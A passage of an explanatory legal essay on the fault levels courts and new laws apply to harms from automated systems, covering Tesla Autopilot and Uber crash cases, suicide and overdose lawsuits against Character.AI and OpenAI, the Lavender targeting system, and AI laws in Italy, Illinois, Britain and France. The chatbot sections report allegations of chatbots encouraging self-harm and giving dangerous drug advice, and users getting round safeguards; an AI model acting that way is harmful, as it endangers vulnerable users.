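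The jury also heard that Tesla had mishandled data from the crash. Tesla complained that the plaintiffs had used this to suggest a cover-up, even though Judge Bloom had ultimately treated it as irrelevant to punitive damages. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, she sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs didn't exist. Withholding data after a crash is poor evidence of what a company thought about the risk beforehand. If the evidence of mishandling influenced the jury, the $200 million partly punishes Tesla for how it treated the data rather than for keeping Autopilot on the road.

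In February 2026, Judge Bloom upheld the verdict, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. On 9 July, the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to reverse the judgment or cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share, arguing that excessive awards deter useful innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed its own brief for Tesla that day, lists the appeal as pending.

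Tesla has won at trial too. In 2023 a California jury found that Autopilot hadn't caused a crash that killed the driver. Fortune (2023) described the trial as the first in a suit blaming Autopilot for a death. A single verdict against Tesla doesn't mean that juries will usually punish a company for a system it knows people misuse.

### Uber and its safety driver

No prosecutor charged Tesla over the Key Largo crash. Prosecutors did consider charging Uber after one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car was driving itself when it hit her as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. Police found that she had been streaming a television show on her phone, though her lawyers said she was only listening to it.

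The NTSB found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and that Uber hadn't designed it to expect pedestrians outside crossings. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during self-driving tests. It had also programmed its own system to wait one second before braking hard, to reduce false alarms. The previous autumn it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Days before the crash, operations manager Robbie Miller emailed executives a warning that Uber's test vehicles were getting damaged nearly every other day.

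In March 2019, the county attorney handling the case said there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no detailed reasons. The NTSB published its findings eight months later. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Endangerment in Arizona requires recklessness, so she admitted a higher level of fault than negligent homicide requires, but did not admit to causing the death.

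Vasquez was much easier to prosecute than Uber. A camera had recorded her looking down, and her duty was simple. Responsibility within Uber was spread among the engineers who delayed the braking, the managers who removed the second crew member and the executives who received Miller's email. A prosecutor would have had to find someone who understood the resulting danger and ignored it, or rely on a rule that attributes the employees' combined failures to the company.

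The researcher Madeleine Elish calls people in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control. The description fits her only partly, since watching the road was her job and she could probably have prevented the death. But Uber could foresee that a person alone in a car that nearly always drives itself would stop paying attention. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

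A civil jury can divide responsibility between a distracted driver and the company, as the Miami jury did. A criminal court can convict both, but only if the prosecutor proves every element against each. This leaves the people nearest the harm exposed to prosecution. A nurse who gives a dose that an AI tool miscalculated could be charged long before anyone finds out who at the supplier knew about the error.

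### The suits over chatbots

Most chatbot lawsuits are against the company, because the person using the chatbot is usually the one harmed. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they claimed wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

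In November 2025, the families' lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025), one of the groups behind the suits, says OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, and three further suits against OpenAI followed in October. The table lists the plaintiffs' allegations, not court findings.

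| Suit | Evidence pleaded | Fault level it is meant to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character.AI (October 2024) | Google had thought similar technology too risky to release; a founder wanted to launch before solving every problem | Negligence, and recklessness for punitive damages |
| Raine v. OpenAI, original claim (August 2025) | Months of safety testing squeezed into a week; 377 of Adam's messages flagged for self-harm; blocking technology not used | Negligence, and recklessness for punitive damages |
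| Raine, amended claim (October 2025) | OpenAI twice relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide | Intentional misconduct |
| Seven suits against OpenAI (November 2025) | Internal warnings that GPT-4o was sycophantic and manipulative; testing procedures bypassed | Negligence and recklessness, with claims of involuntary manslaughter and assisting suicide |
| Kentucky v. Character.AI (January 2026) | Weak age checks and safeguards; children exposed to sexual content and encouragement of self-harm | Wilful breach of consumer law, for penalties |
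| Habib, Hill and Works v. OpenAI (October 2026) | OpenAI chose to release a product designed to exploit vulnerable users | Negligence, manslaughter and deliberately encouraging suicide |

Arshad (2025) reports in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* that the Raines' lawyers say they will prove OpenAI rushed its product out to make billions. Shortened testing is good evidence of negligence if a reasonable developer would have taken longer. To show recklessness, the lawyers also need evidence that someone at OpenAI knew the missing tests might have revealed a serious danger. An email from a safety researcher asking for another month of testing would help much more than the launch date alone.

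The allegation that OpenAI ignored flags brings the case closer to *Benavides*. If it is right, OpenAI's software flagged Adam as at risk hundreds of times, much as Autopilot kept locking McGee out. But no published evidence shows that an employee read those flags while Adam was alive. The Raines also allege that OpenAI had software to stop conversations when users asked for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for self-harm. This partly fills the gap because, if it is true, someone at the company may have considered an available precaution and rejected it.

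The plaintiffs cite the relaxed safeguards to try to prove their most serious charge. The amended complaint alleges that OpenAI once told ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, just before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly told the model to stay in such conversations, and in February 2025 it allegedly dropped suicide from its list of prohibited topics. According to the complaint, Adam's use of ChatGPT then rose from a few dozen chats a day to about 300.

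OpenAI may have made these changes for safety, since someone in crisis may be worse off if a chatbot abruptly ends the conversation. The case for intent therefore depends on why the company made them. Evidence that a clinical adviser recommended the changes would weaken that case. A memo describing more suicides as acceptable in return for longer conversations would come close to proving that the company accepted the harm.

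Proving intentional misconduct would also help the family seek punitive damages, although California doesn't always require intent for them. To win them from a company, the family must also show that an officer, director or managing agent was personally at fault or approved the conduct, so it matters what senior executives knew about the launch. Proof of intent could also weaken OpenAI's defence, which relies partly on its terms of use, because California law doesn't let a company use a contract to escape liability for wilful injury.

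OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports its argument that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back several years. OpenAI also says that he broke its terms by using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and getting round its safeguards. His earlier suicidal thoughts matter to causation. The referrals support OpenAI's claim that it tried to prevent harm, but they also show that its system repeatedly detected the danger. Terms that teenagers predictably ignore are no better a safeguard than a car manual that tells drivers to stay on highways.

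### What judges have decided so far

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Megan Garcia's case proceed, including claims that Character.AI was a defective product, but dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the US Constitution. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so she didn't decide whether Character.AI had done anything wrong.

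Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms, so no jury will decide what the companies knew about the danger to those children. Kentucky sued within days. Its consumer law allows penalties of up to $2,000 for each wilful violation, and the state needn't prove that anyone meant to hurt a child.

The manslaughter claims in the OpenAI cases are civil. In one of the November suits, over the death of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin, Tech Justice Law explains that the manslaughter claim supports a claim of *negligence per se*, a doctrine under which breaking a law meant to protect people can establish negligence. A court that accepted the manslaughter claim wouldn't be convicting OpenAI of a crime, or necessarily finding that it had acted recklessly.

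The October suits concern Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, and two adults who say ChatGPT made them psychotic. Tech Justice Law (2026) expects the suits to join a group of cases that San Francisco's Superior Court is handling together. Tech Justice Law accuses OpenAI of a "deliberate and voluntary decision" to release a dangerous product, but almost every product release is deliberate, so that alone doesn't show intent to harm.

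Another suit closely resembles the case of the medication chatbot. Sam Nelson died of an accidental overdose in May 2025, and Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* says he had followed advice from ChatGPT. His parents' lawyers will want to know how often OpenAI's tests produced dangerous advice about drugs, who saw the results, and what it would have cost to block such answers.

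### The facts that moved a court beyond negligence

Judge Bloom let the Miami jury consider punitive damages because Tesla had been warned about the specific problem, could have fixed it, and kept selling the system without the fix. The California court that upheld punitive damages over the Ford Pinto relied on similar evidence from Ford's own crash tests.

Courts have been less persuaded by general knowledge of failures. Eight earlier crashes weren't enough to support a claim for punitive damages by Banner's family once the appeal court had decided that no better technology was available. A company whose model still fails after it has installed every workable safeguard therefore has a good defence to such a claim. It loses that defence if a competitor has a cheap safeguard that works, or if the company uses one itself for a less serious problem, as the Raines allege.

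A financial motive strengthens such a case only when it explains why the company left out the fix. The plaintiffs in Miami argued that Tesla let Autopilot run on unsuitable roads to collect more driving data. That motive could explain the delay to the jury, which Tesla's desire to sell cars alone could not have done.

More verdicts would show whether other juries reason the same way, but companies often settle before trial. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports one such settlement. The driver died in 2023 when his Tesla hit a fire engine on a California motorway, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The judge had dismissed a claim that Tesla concealed Autopilot's defects but allowed the family to argue that Tesla had misled buyers about what Autopilot could do. Tesla settled in September 2026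 on confidential terms.

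## Can using a targeting system with a known error rate be a war crime?

The clearest reported case of people measuring a system's error rate and then approving its use comes from the war in Gaza. In *‘Lavender’*, published by the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call, the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) described an Israeli military system that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. His sources were six intelligence officers who had helped generate targets with AI.

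According to these officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections about two weeks into the war and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. From then on, officers had to treat a name on the list almost as an order, and one source told Abraham that mistakes "were treated statistically." For junior militants, officers checked identity only by confirming that the target was a man, which one said took him 20 seconds. The army usually bombed these men at home, at night, with their families.

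At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. A post for the Lieber Institute at West Point, the American military academy, notes that a 10% error rate could mean thousands of misidentified civilians, although the army didn't strike everyone on the list.

If the sample was 300 names and 30 were wrong, chance variation alone means the true error rate could have been from about 7% to 14%. The rate also depended on the score at which someone became a target, and one officer said the army lowered that score on days when it ran short of targets. If the 1,000 highest-scoring names are 90% correct and the next 1,000 are only 70% correct, the error rate for the whole list is 20%. The check also measured affiliation with Hamas, which isn't the legal test. An army may attack members of an armed group and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, but not a police officer or rescue worker merely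 because Hamas runs the government. Some of the "correct" names may therefore have belonged to people the army had no right to attack.

### The army's denial

The Israel Defence Forces (IDF) reject this account. Their statement to the Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), says that they don't use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one. A longer IDF explanation (2024) describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence. Under IDF rules, an analyst must examine each target independently, another officer must approve it, and a commander must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. The explanation, last updated in October 2026, gives no error rate.

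Part of the disagreement is between rules and practice, because an army can require independent checks and still have units that skip them for several weeks. The two sides also disagree about what Lavender does. Abraham obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants and then ranks them. The speaker may have meant a different tool, but the army evidently had one that made this kind of prediction.

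Later reporting adds witnesses but doesn't establish the error rate. A Washington Post investigation carried by the NZ Herald drew on interviews with more than a dozen people, some of whom said automation had made it easier to accept more civilian deaths. In September 2026, *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) introduced a documentary with testimony from 24 soldiers. The documentary isn't fully independent confirmation, since Abraham also wrote the first report. A prosecutor would still need the sample check itself, or officers willing to testify about it.

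### Two tests of fault

The International Criminal Court (ICC) can try crimes committed in Gaza because Palestine has joined the court, though Israel has not. The court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, generally requires intent and knowledge for a conviction. Under Article 30, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

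The court's judges at first disagreed about whether that wording covers dolus eventualis. One chamber ruled in 2007 that it does, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, but another ruled two years later that it does not. In 2014 the judges who convicted Germain Katanga, also a Congolese militia leader, required virtual certainty. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) cites that case as confirming that neither recklessness nor dolus eventualis is enough.

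The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a lower standard. Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb troops who shelled and sniped at civilians during the siege of Sarajevo. In 2003, his trial judges applied Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims that makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". They held that the word covers recklessness but not negligence.

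The judges took this reading from the Red Cross commentary on the treaty, which describes a reckless person as someone who isn't certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. That is closer to dolus eventualis than to English recklessness, which doesn't require acceptance. The judges added that if the attacker wasn't sure who the target was, the prosecutor must show that no reasonable person could have believed the target was a combatant.

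The two treaties also define the crime differently. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that the Rome Statute punishes directing an attack against civilians, whether or not anyone dies, while the Protocol requires death or serious injury. Under the Protocol, a prosecutor would therefore have to find actual victims whom Lavender had wrongly marked, rather than rely on an expected number of victims.

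### One strike or a thousand

Suppose an army uses a system with a 10% error rate to choose 1,000 targets, and bombs them all. It should expect to attack about 100 wrong people. If the errors are independent, the number will almost certainly be between 70 and 130, and the chance of at least one wrong target passes 99% by the 44th strike. Yet each officer who approves a single strike can say that the target was 90% likely to be a militant.

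| Act judged | What the person knows | Article 30 | *Galić* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving one strike | There is a 10% chance that the target is a civilian | Not met | Probably not met, unless something about this target raised a doubt |
| Approving the system for 1,000 strikes | About 100 targets will be civilians | Deaths virtually certain, but it is doubtful that anyone directed an attack at civilians | Acceptance is plausible; guilt depends on whether the army skipped feasible checks |

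A single strike clearly does not meet the Article 30 standard, because the officer means to kill a militant and a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong is nowhere near virtual certainty. The *Galić* test is harder to apply. An officer who says "this may be the wrong man, but so be it" has accepted the possibility of killing a civilian. But a reasonable person could still believe that a target was a militant on 90% odds, at least if there was no time to find out more. That changes if the officer hears a teenager's voice on the phone. Abraham's sources said that many errors arose because a militant had given his phone to a son or brother, and that the check for a male voice could not detect this.

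The commander who approves the system for all 1,000 strikes knows much more about the outcome, because they can predict quite accurately how many names are wrong, though not which ones. Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, warns that systems that learn from data can be hard to predict, which makes it harder to prove that a person was aware of what would follow. A measured error rate largely removes that difficulty for the total number of errors.

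A prosecutor could therefore argue that the commander knew civilians would die in the ordinary course of events. But any large enough campaign would satisfy that test, as with the firm that knows someone will be hurt across millions of uses. Even if only 1% of strikes hit the wrong person, a campaign of 1,000 strikes would hit 10 wrong people on average, and the chance of hitting none would be about 0.004%.

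The case against the commander is stronger than the case against the firm. Each person on the list has a 10% chance of being there by mistake, and the army has every name and can recheck any of them before it attacks. The commander still differs from someone who wants civilians dead, because correcting the list would serve the commander's goal.

Under the Rome Statute, the prosecutor must also prove that the army directed its attacks against civilians. ICC judges have accepted that an indiscriminate attack may qualify, depending on the attacker's state of mind. If 70% of the names were wrong and the army kept attacking, a court could reasonably infer that the army was content to attack anybody. If 10% were wrong, that inference would be weak without other evidence.

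*Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites as other evidence an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting early in the war, at which the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he didn't care about targets and told the army to "bring down buildings". Ben Daniel argues that once a system produces targets by the thousand, examining attacks one at a time reveals almost nothing about the result. That is a good objection to looking only at single strikes, but a court that found leaders wanted to kill civilians wouldn't need the error rate to establish intent. The rate matters most in judging a commander who wanted to kill only militants and knew how often the system would misidentify them.

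The *Galić* test is more useful when applied to the system as a whole. One of Abraham's sources defended the use of Lavender for junior militants by saying that an officer accepts the margin of error and the risk of attacking by mistake, and has "to live with it". That is close to a definition of dolus eventualis. Accepting the risk doesn't make every campaign criminal, because a grave breach must also violate one of the Protocol's other rules, which include a duty to do everything feasible to verify targets. Requiring such a violation limits liability much as the word "unjustifiable" does in the American definition of recklessness.

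The families in the bombed houses are a separate issue, because officers expected them to die in each strike. Showing that the officers knew of this harm doesn't require adding up small risks. Two sources said that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The relevant crime is launching an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. The error rate cuts the expected advantage of each strike by a tenth, which makes any one strike slightly harder to defend. But if five other people are at home each time, the 100 mistaken strikes kill 500 of them for no military gain.

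### Bo's responsibility gap

Marta Bo, an expert on international criminal law, argues in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap* (2021) that the present law leaves a gap, because someone who uses AI to choose targets may knowingly accept the risk of killing civilians without intending to attack them. She would therefore interpret the war crime of attacking civilians to cover people who act with dolus eventualis or recklessness.

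Bo doesn't expect this to close the gap in most cases, because working with a machine changes what people understand about the risks they take. An officer who sees a name and a score, with no explanation, may know that the system makes mistakes but have no reason to doubt that particular name. People also tend to trust a machine's answer too much, which is known as automation bias. This convincingly describes the officer with 20 seconds per target. It applies much less to whoever approved the lists after the sample check, because that person knew the error rate and could have asked for more checks.

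Kevin Jon Heller, another scholar of international criminal law, objects that war already has such a gap. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank commits no war crime, and neither does one whose missile unexpectedly malfunctions. Heller argues that autonomous weapons would be a reason for concern only if they made the gap larger, and he expects them to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do.

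*Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) argues that nobody has good figures for human error in targeting. States haven't agreed on a tolerable error rate for machines, and a rate measured on one sample may not hold when the fighting changes. People and machines also influence each other's decisions, so it is often impossible to say whose error killed someone.

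Heller is right that 10% means little without a comparison. If analysts working alone had been wrong 20% of the time, Lavender would have halved the mistakes in the same number of strikes. But Lavender also let the army attack thousands of junior militants it hadn't previously tracked, so the alternative for many of the wrongly marked men was no strike at all. Heller's missile example also assumes that the soldier didn't suspect a fault, whereas the officers who used Lavender reportedly knew of one and had measured it.

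### Checking targets, commanders and states

One reply to Bo is that the duty to verify targets already covers doubtful ones. Michael Schmitt, a professor at West Point, defends Lavender on this basis in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). He argues that it can give an analyst all the available information, and that failing to use such a tool might sometimes breach the duty. The law requires reasonable grounds to believe that a target is lawful, not certainty, and a 20-second review may be only one of several steps. Schmitt relied on the IDF's description and had no first-hand knowledge of how it used the system. He called reports that analysts accepted whatever the system produced "especially troubling".

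How much checking is feasible depends on the time available. Suppose properly reviewing the raw intelligence takes two hours per name and catches half the errors. Fifty analysts working ten hours a day could review 1,000 names in four days and prevent about 50 mistaken strikes. An army can't wait four days to strike a man who is firing a rocket, but it is hard to see why it couldn't wait to strike a junior militant whom it plans to bomb whenever he next goes home. Abraham's sources attributed the lack of checks mainly to limited manpower and constant pressure for more targets.

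Failing to verify a target breaks the laws of war, but the Rome Statute doesn't make it a crime in itself. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) concludes that using Lavender led to systematic violations of those laws. Even if that conclusion is right, a prosecutor would still have to prove a particular person's state of mind.

Another option is to prosecute the commanders under Article 28 of the Rome Statute. A military commander can be guilty if they should have known that their troops were committing crimes and they failed to take reasonable steps to stop them. This standard is close to negligence, so it seems to avoid the problem with Article 30. But it applies only if the troops committed a crime, and they may not have if each officer honestly believed that the target was a militant. A prosecutor would then have to charge the commander for approving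 the system, and Article 30 would apply again.

The last reply is to hold the state responsible, which is how Pacholska (2022) approaches errors by military AI in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when soldiers exceed their orders, and a court needn't find one person who both knew the error rate and approved the strikes. The state may then owe compensation to the families of people it attacked without proper checks.

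Compensation from the state would help the victims more than convicting one officer, if they could find a court with power to hear the claim. South Africa's case against Israel at the International Court of Justice rests on the Genocide Convention, so the judges can't order compensation merely because the army failed to verify its targets.

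## Which new laws set a fault level for AI, and where do they set it?

So far, courts and prosecutors have mostly had to apply fault levels that legislators wrote without AI in mind. Italy now has one written specifically for AI. Since 30 September 2026, it has been a crime there to leave out the safety measures of a high-risk AI system, intentionally or through gross negligence, if the omission puts people in danger.

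### Italy's new offence

In September 2025, Law 132 authorised the Italian government to write new AI offences. The government sent parliament a draft in June 2026. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reports that the draft became Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September. The decree adds Article 437-bis to the criminal code, directly after the older offence of deliberately failing to install equipment that prevents workplace accidents.

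The June text appears in Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026). It covers anyone who omits the technical safety measures prescribed for designing, training, producing, selling or professionally using a high-risk system, if those measures are suitable for preventing malfunctions or tampering. It also covers anyone who omits human oversight. The omission must create a concrete danger to people or to the state, but nobody has to be hurt.

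| Conduct | Fault | Basic prison term | Term for the graver dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out safety measures or oversight | Intent | 1 to 5 years | 2 to 8 years |
| Leaving out safety measures or oversight | Gross negligence | 8 months to 4 years 2 months | 16 months to 6 years 8 months |
| Tampering with a high-risk system | Intent | 2 to 6 years | 3 to 10 years |

The second row applies the draft's reduction of one-sixth to one-third for gross negligence. The draft listed danger to public safety under both the basic and the longer term for omissions. According to NT+ Diritto, the decree as adopted keeps the longer term for danger to the security of the state.

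In August the government also introduced a separate rule for professional users who intentionally omit human oversight (Rinaldini 2026, *Intelligenza artificiale*). Italian courts read "intentionally" in the former offence of abuse of office as excluding dolus eventualis. If they read it the same way here, the rule would not cover a hospital that merely accepted the risk of leaving a dosing tool unsupervised.

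The offence covers only systems that are high-risk under the EU's AI Act. These include AI that is part of a product needing an outside safety assessment, and AI for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, hiring and policing. A medication chatbot sold as a medical device would probably qualify, but a general chatbot that people ask about medicines probably would not. The offence would therefore be hard to apply to Grok's images or to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, even though, unlike computer-misuse law, it doesn't require anyone to have intended a break-in.

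### What the Italian prosecutor has to prove

The intentional version of the offence is much easier to prove than intentional homicide. A prosecutor must show that managers knowingly left out a safety measure, and probably that they accepted the resulting danger, but not that they accepted a death. The judges in the ThyssenKrupp case did not believe that the chief executive had accepted a deadly fire, but he had deliberately postponed the fire system.

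The difference between acceptance and misplaced confidence also matters less. In Turin, it meant the difference between a sentence of sixteen and a half years and one of under ten. Under Article 437-bis, gross negligence lowers the basic maximum only from five years to four years and two months. The distinction between gross and ordinary negligence now matters more, because the offence doesn't cover ordinary negligence.

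Piva, in *AI*, expects judges to borrow their indicators of gross negligence from medical cases. These indicators include the defendant's role, how new the technology is, and testing. A firm that tested its chatbot and added a filter that worked would have good evidence that it wasn't grossly negligent. If a firm exceeded its own limit twentyfold and then left out a $50,000 filter, those facts would make up most of the case against it. A firm that never tested has less protection under a gross negligence rule than under a recklessness rule, because gross negligence doesn't require anyone to have noticed the danger.

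"Concrete danger" may be harder to establish. Rinaldini stresses that a missing measure is a crime only if it actually causes such a danger. One conversation with the medication chatbot carries a one-in-a-million risk of serious injury, which hardly puts that user in concrete danger. But in Italian criminal law, public safety means the safety of an indefinite number of people, so a prosecutor could point to the ten serious injuries that the firm expects each month among users it can't name. The victims' anonymity would then help the prosecution, whereas in American tort law it helps the company argue that it lacked intent.

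Courts can fine the company too, by between 600 and 1,000 units, each worth about €258 to €1,549, so the maximum is around €1.5 million. The $2 million filter would cost roughly that much in a year, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent. Courts can also suspend the company's licences, bar it from public contracts and subsidies, or stop it from advertising, but they can't close it down.

Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* explains that a company is liable only if the offence served its interest or gave it an advantage, such as lower spending on safety checks or a faster launch. A wish to launch sooner could easily satisfy this condition, though it is weak evidence that managers accepted a death. Rinaldini adds that a company can be liable even if nobody identifies the individual offender. This would help prosecutors where knowledge was scattered, as it apparently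 was at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. They would still have to prove the offence, including its level of fault.

### Meta's objections

Meta asked parliament to change the draft. In its submission, *Dlgs di adeguamento della normativa nazionale alle disposizioni dell'AI Act*, it argued that the offence was too vague because no technical standard defines "suitable" measures. Meta said that judges would decide only after something had gone wrong what a developer should have done, and that even a company whose system was certified as meeting every requirement of the AI Act could be prosecuted.

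Meta also pointed out that the AI Act relies on administrative fines. A developer could act lawfully in 26 member states and face prison in Italy for the same conduct. According to Meta, Denmark was the only other member state with added criminal provisions, which carried only fines.

The submission overstates the penalties by citing up to ten years in prison for omitting safety measures. In the draft, that maximum applied only to tampering. The limit to gross negligence also answers part of the complaint about vagueness. In Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), the government explains that it wanted to punish only glaring failures in a field where technical standards change quickly. It took the idea from a 2017 law on doctors' liability.

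The comparison with doctors partly supports Meta, though, because the 2017 law protects doctors who follow official guidelines and the draft gave AI developers no equivalent protection. Meta's argument about timing is stronger. Meta says the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply until 2 December 2027, but the Italian offence is already in force. Since the draft punishes people for omitting "prescribed" measures, a defence lawyer can argue that nothing yet prescribes them.

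Meta wanted criminal liability to depend on whether the defendant had breached a specific duty it had under the AI Act. This would make the offence clearer, but it would also excuse a company that followed the rules while knowing about a danger the rules didn't address. Suppose the medication chatbot had a certificate, and only the firm's own tests revealed that it failed much more often on infant doses. The firm could fairly cite the certificate against a charge that it used the wrong testing method, but not against a charge that it ignored what its tests found.

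### The Illinois shield

A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would free the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol and transparency reports. As introduced, the bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than $100 million of computing. A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It could result from someone using the model to make a chemical weapon, for example, or from the model acting by itself in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

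OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that the approach focused on the most serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill because it believed transparency rules should come with accountability rather than protection from liability.

The threshold has the odd effect of making it harder to sue over a larger disaster. Families could sue for negligence if a developer's careless mistake led its agents to cause 90 deaths, but would have to prove recklessness if the same mistake caused 110. If the concern is that a single disaster might bankrupt any developer, so the threat of unlimited liability adds little deterrence, that is a better argument for compulsory insurance or a cap on damages. Either would leave the families with some compensation.

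A developer that didn't publish the reports would lose the shield and face ordinary negligence claims. But the reports would also disclose how often its safeguards fail, which would make its awareness of the risk easy to prove. The argument in court would then be about whether the risk was justified. A developer would have good reason to publish a thorough protocol, but less reason to pay for a safeguard if leaving it out would be merely negligent.

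SB 3261, a rival Illinois bill, instead required large developers to publish plans for protecting the public and children. Under such rules, a state can act when a company breaks its duties, without waiting for a disaster or proving that anyone accepted one. The measured failure rate then matters mainly for checking whether the company followed its plan.

### Laws for automated vehicles

Legislators started on vehicles earlier, because a car that drives itself leaves the usual defendant, the driver, with little to answer for.

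Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. A company is responsible for each authorised vehicle and answers to a regulator.

The Act's most relevant offence is giving the regulator false or misleading information about safety, or withholding information that the company has to provide. The company has a defence if it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. The penalties are heavier if the hidden problem leads to a death or serious injury. A prosecutor therefore doesn't have to show that managers accepted anybody's death. A company with a bad test result is legally safer if it discloses it, and the regulator can then decide whether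 the vehicle should stay on the road. This is a sensible way to treat a measured failure rate, but it depends on the regulator having the expertise to understand the figure.

France sets the fault level for self-driving cars at ordinary criminal negligence. Under a 2021 ordinance, the driver isn't criminally responsible while the automated system controls the car in its permitted conditions, but the manufacturer can be guilty of negligent killing or injury if a court finds it at fault. French law requires a more serious fault from an individual who causes a death indirectly, but ordinary negligence is enough for a company. A manufacturer that knew its cars sometimes failed to detect cyclists and left out an affordable fix could therefore be convicted without proof of gross negligence. This gives it a stronger reason to add the fix than an Italian developer has.

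Singapore has relied more on supervised trials. Changes to its Road Traffic Act in 2017 let the government write special rules for testing automated vehicles and exempt participants from some traffic laws. A committee reviewing the criminal code in 2018 considered an offence for people who endanger others by making or using computer programs rashly or negligently, but did not recommend it. Trial conditions can require a company to report failures and stop after an accident, which suits a technology whose risks nobody has measured well, but they give much less guidance once millions of people are using a product.

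### Florida and the Council of Europe

Florida's attorney general wants new penalties for chatbot companies that abet crimes. The state's accomplice rule requires an accomplice to intend that the crime be committed, so the new penalties would change little unless they came with a lower fault level.

If knowledge of the user's plan were enough, the company would risk prosecution once an employee read a conversation about a planned shooting and did nothing. That could discourage companies from having people read flagged conversations. An offence that also covered companies that *should have known* would remove this incentive, but lawmakers would need to specify how much monitoring is reasonable. Otherwise, a company might report thousands of innocent users to the police to protect itself.

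The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has a more general convention on AI and human rights, dating from 2024. It requires states to manage risks and provide remedies, but lets them choose the level of fault for crimes. In 2020, the organisation's committee on crime problems studied a separate instrument on AI and criminal law, with automated driving as a main example. A common rule would answer Meta's complaint about developers facing prison in only one country. Agreement would be difficult, because states that recognise dolus eventualis and states that use recklessness draw the lines between levels of fault in different places.

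### Liability without fault

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put into national law a directive that makes fault irrelevant to many claims for compensation. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person who suffers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, can claim from the manufacturer by proving a defect, the damage and a causal link. The rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

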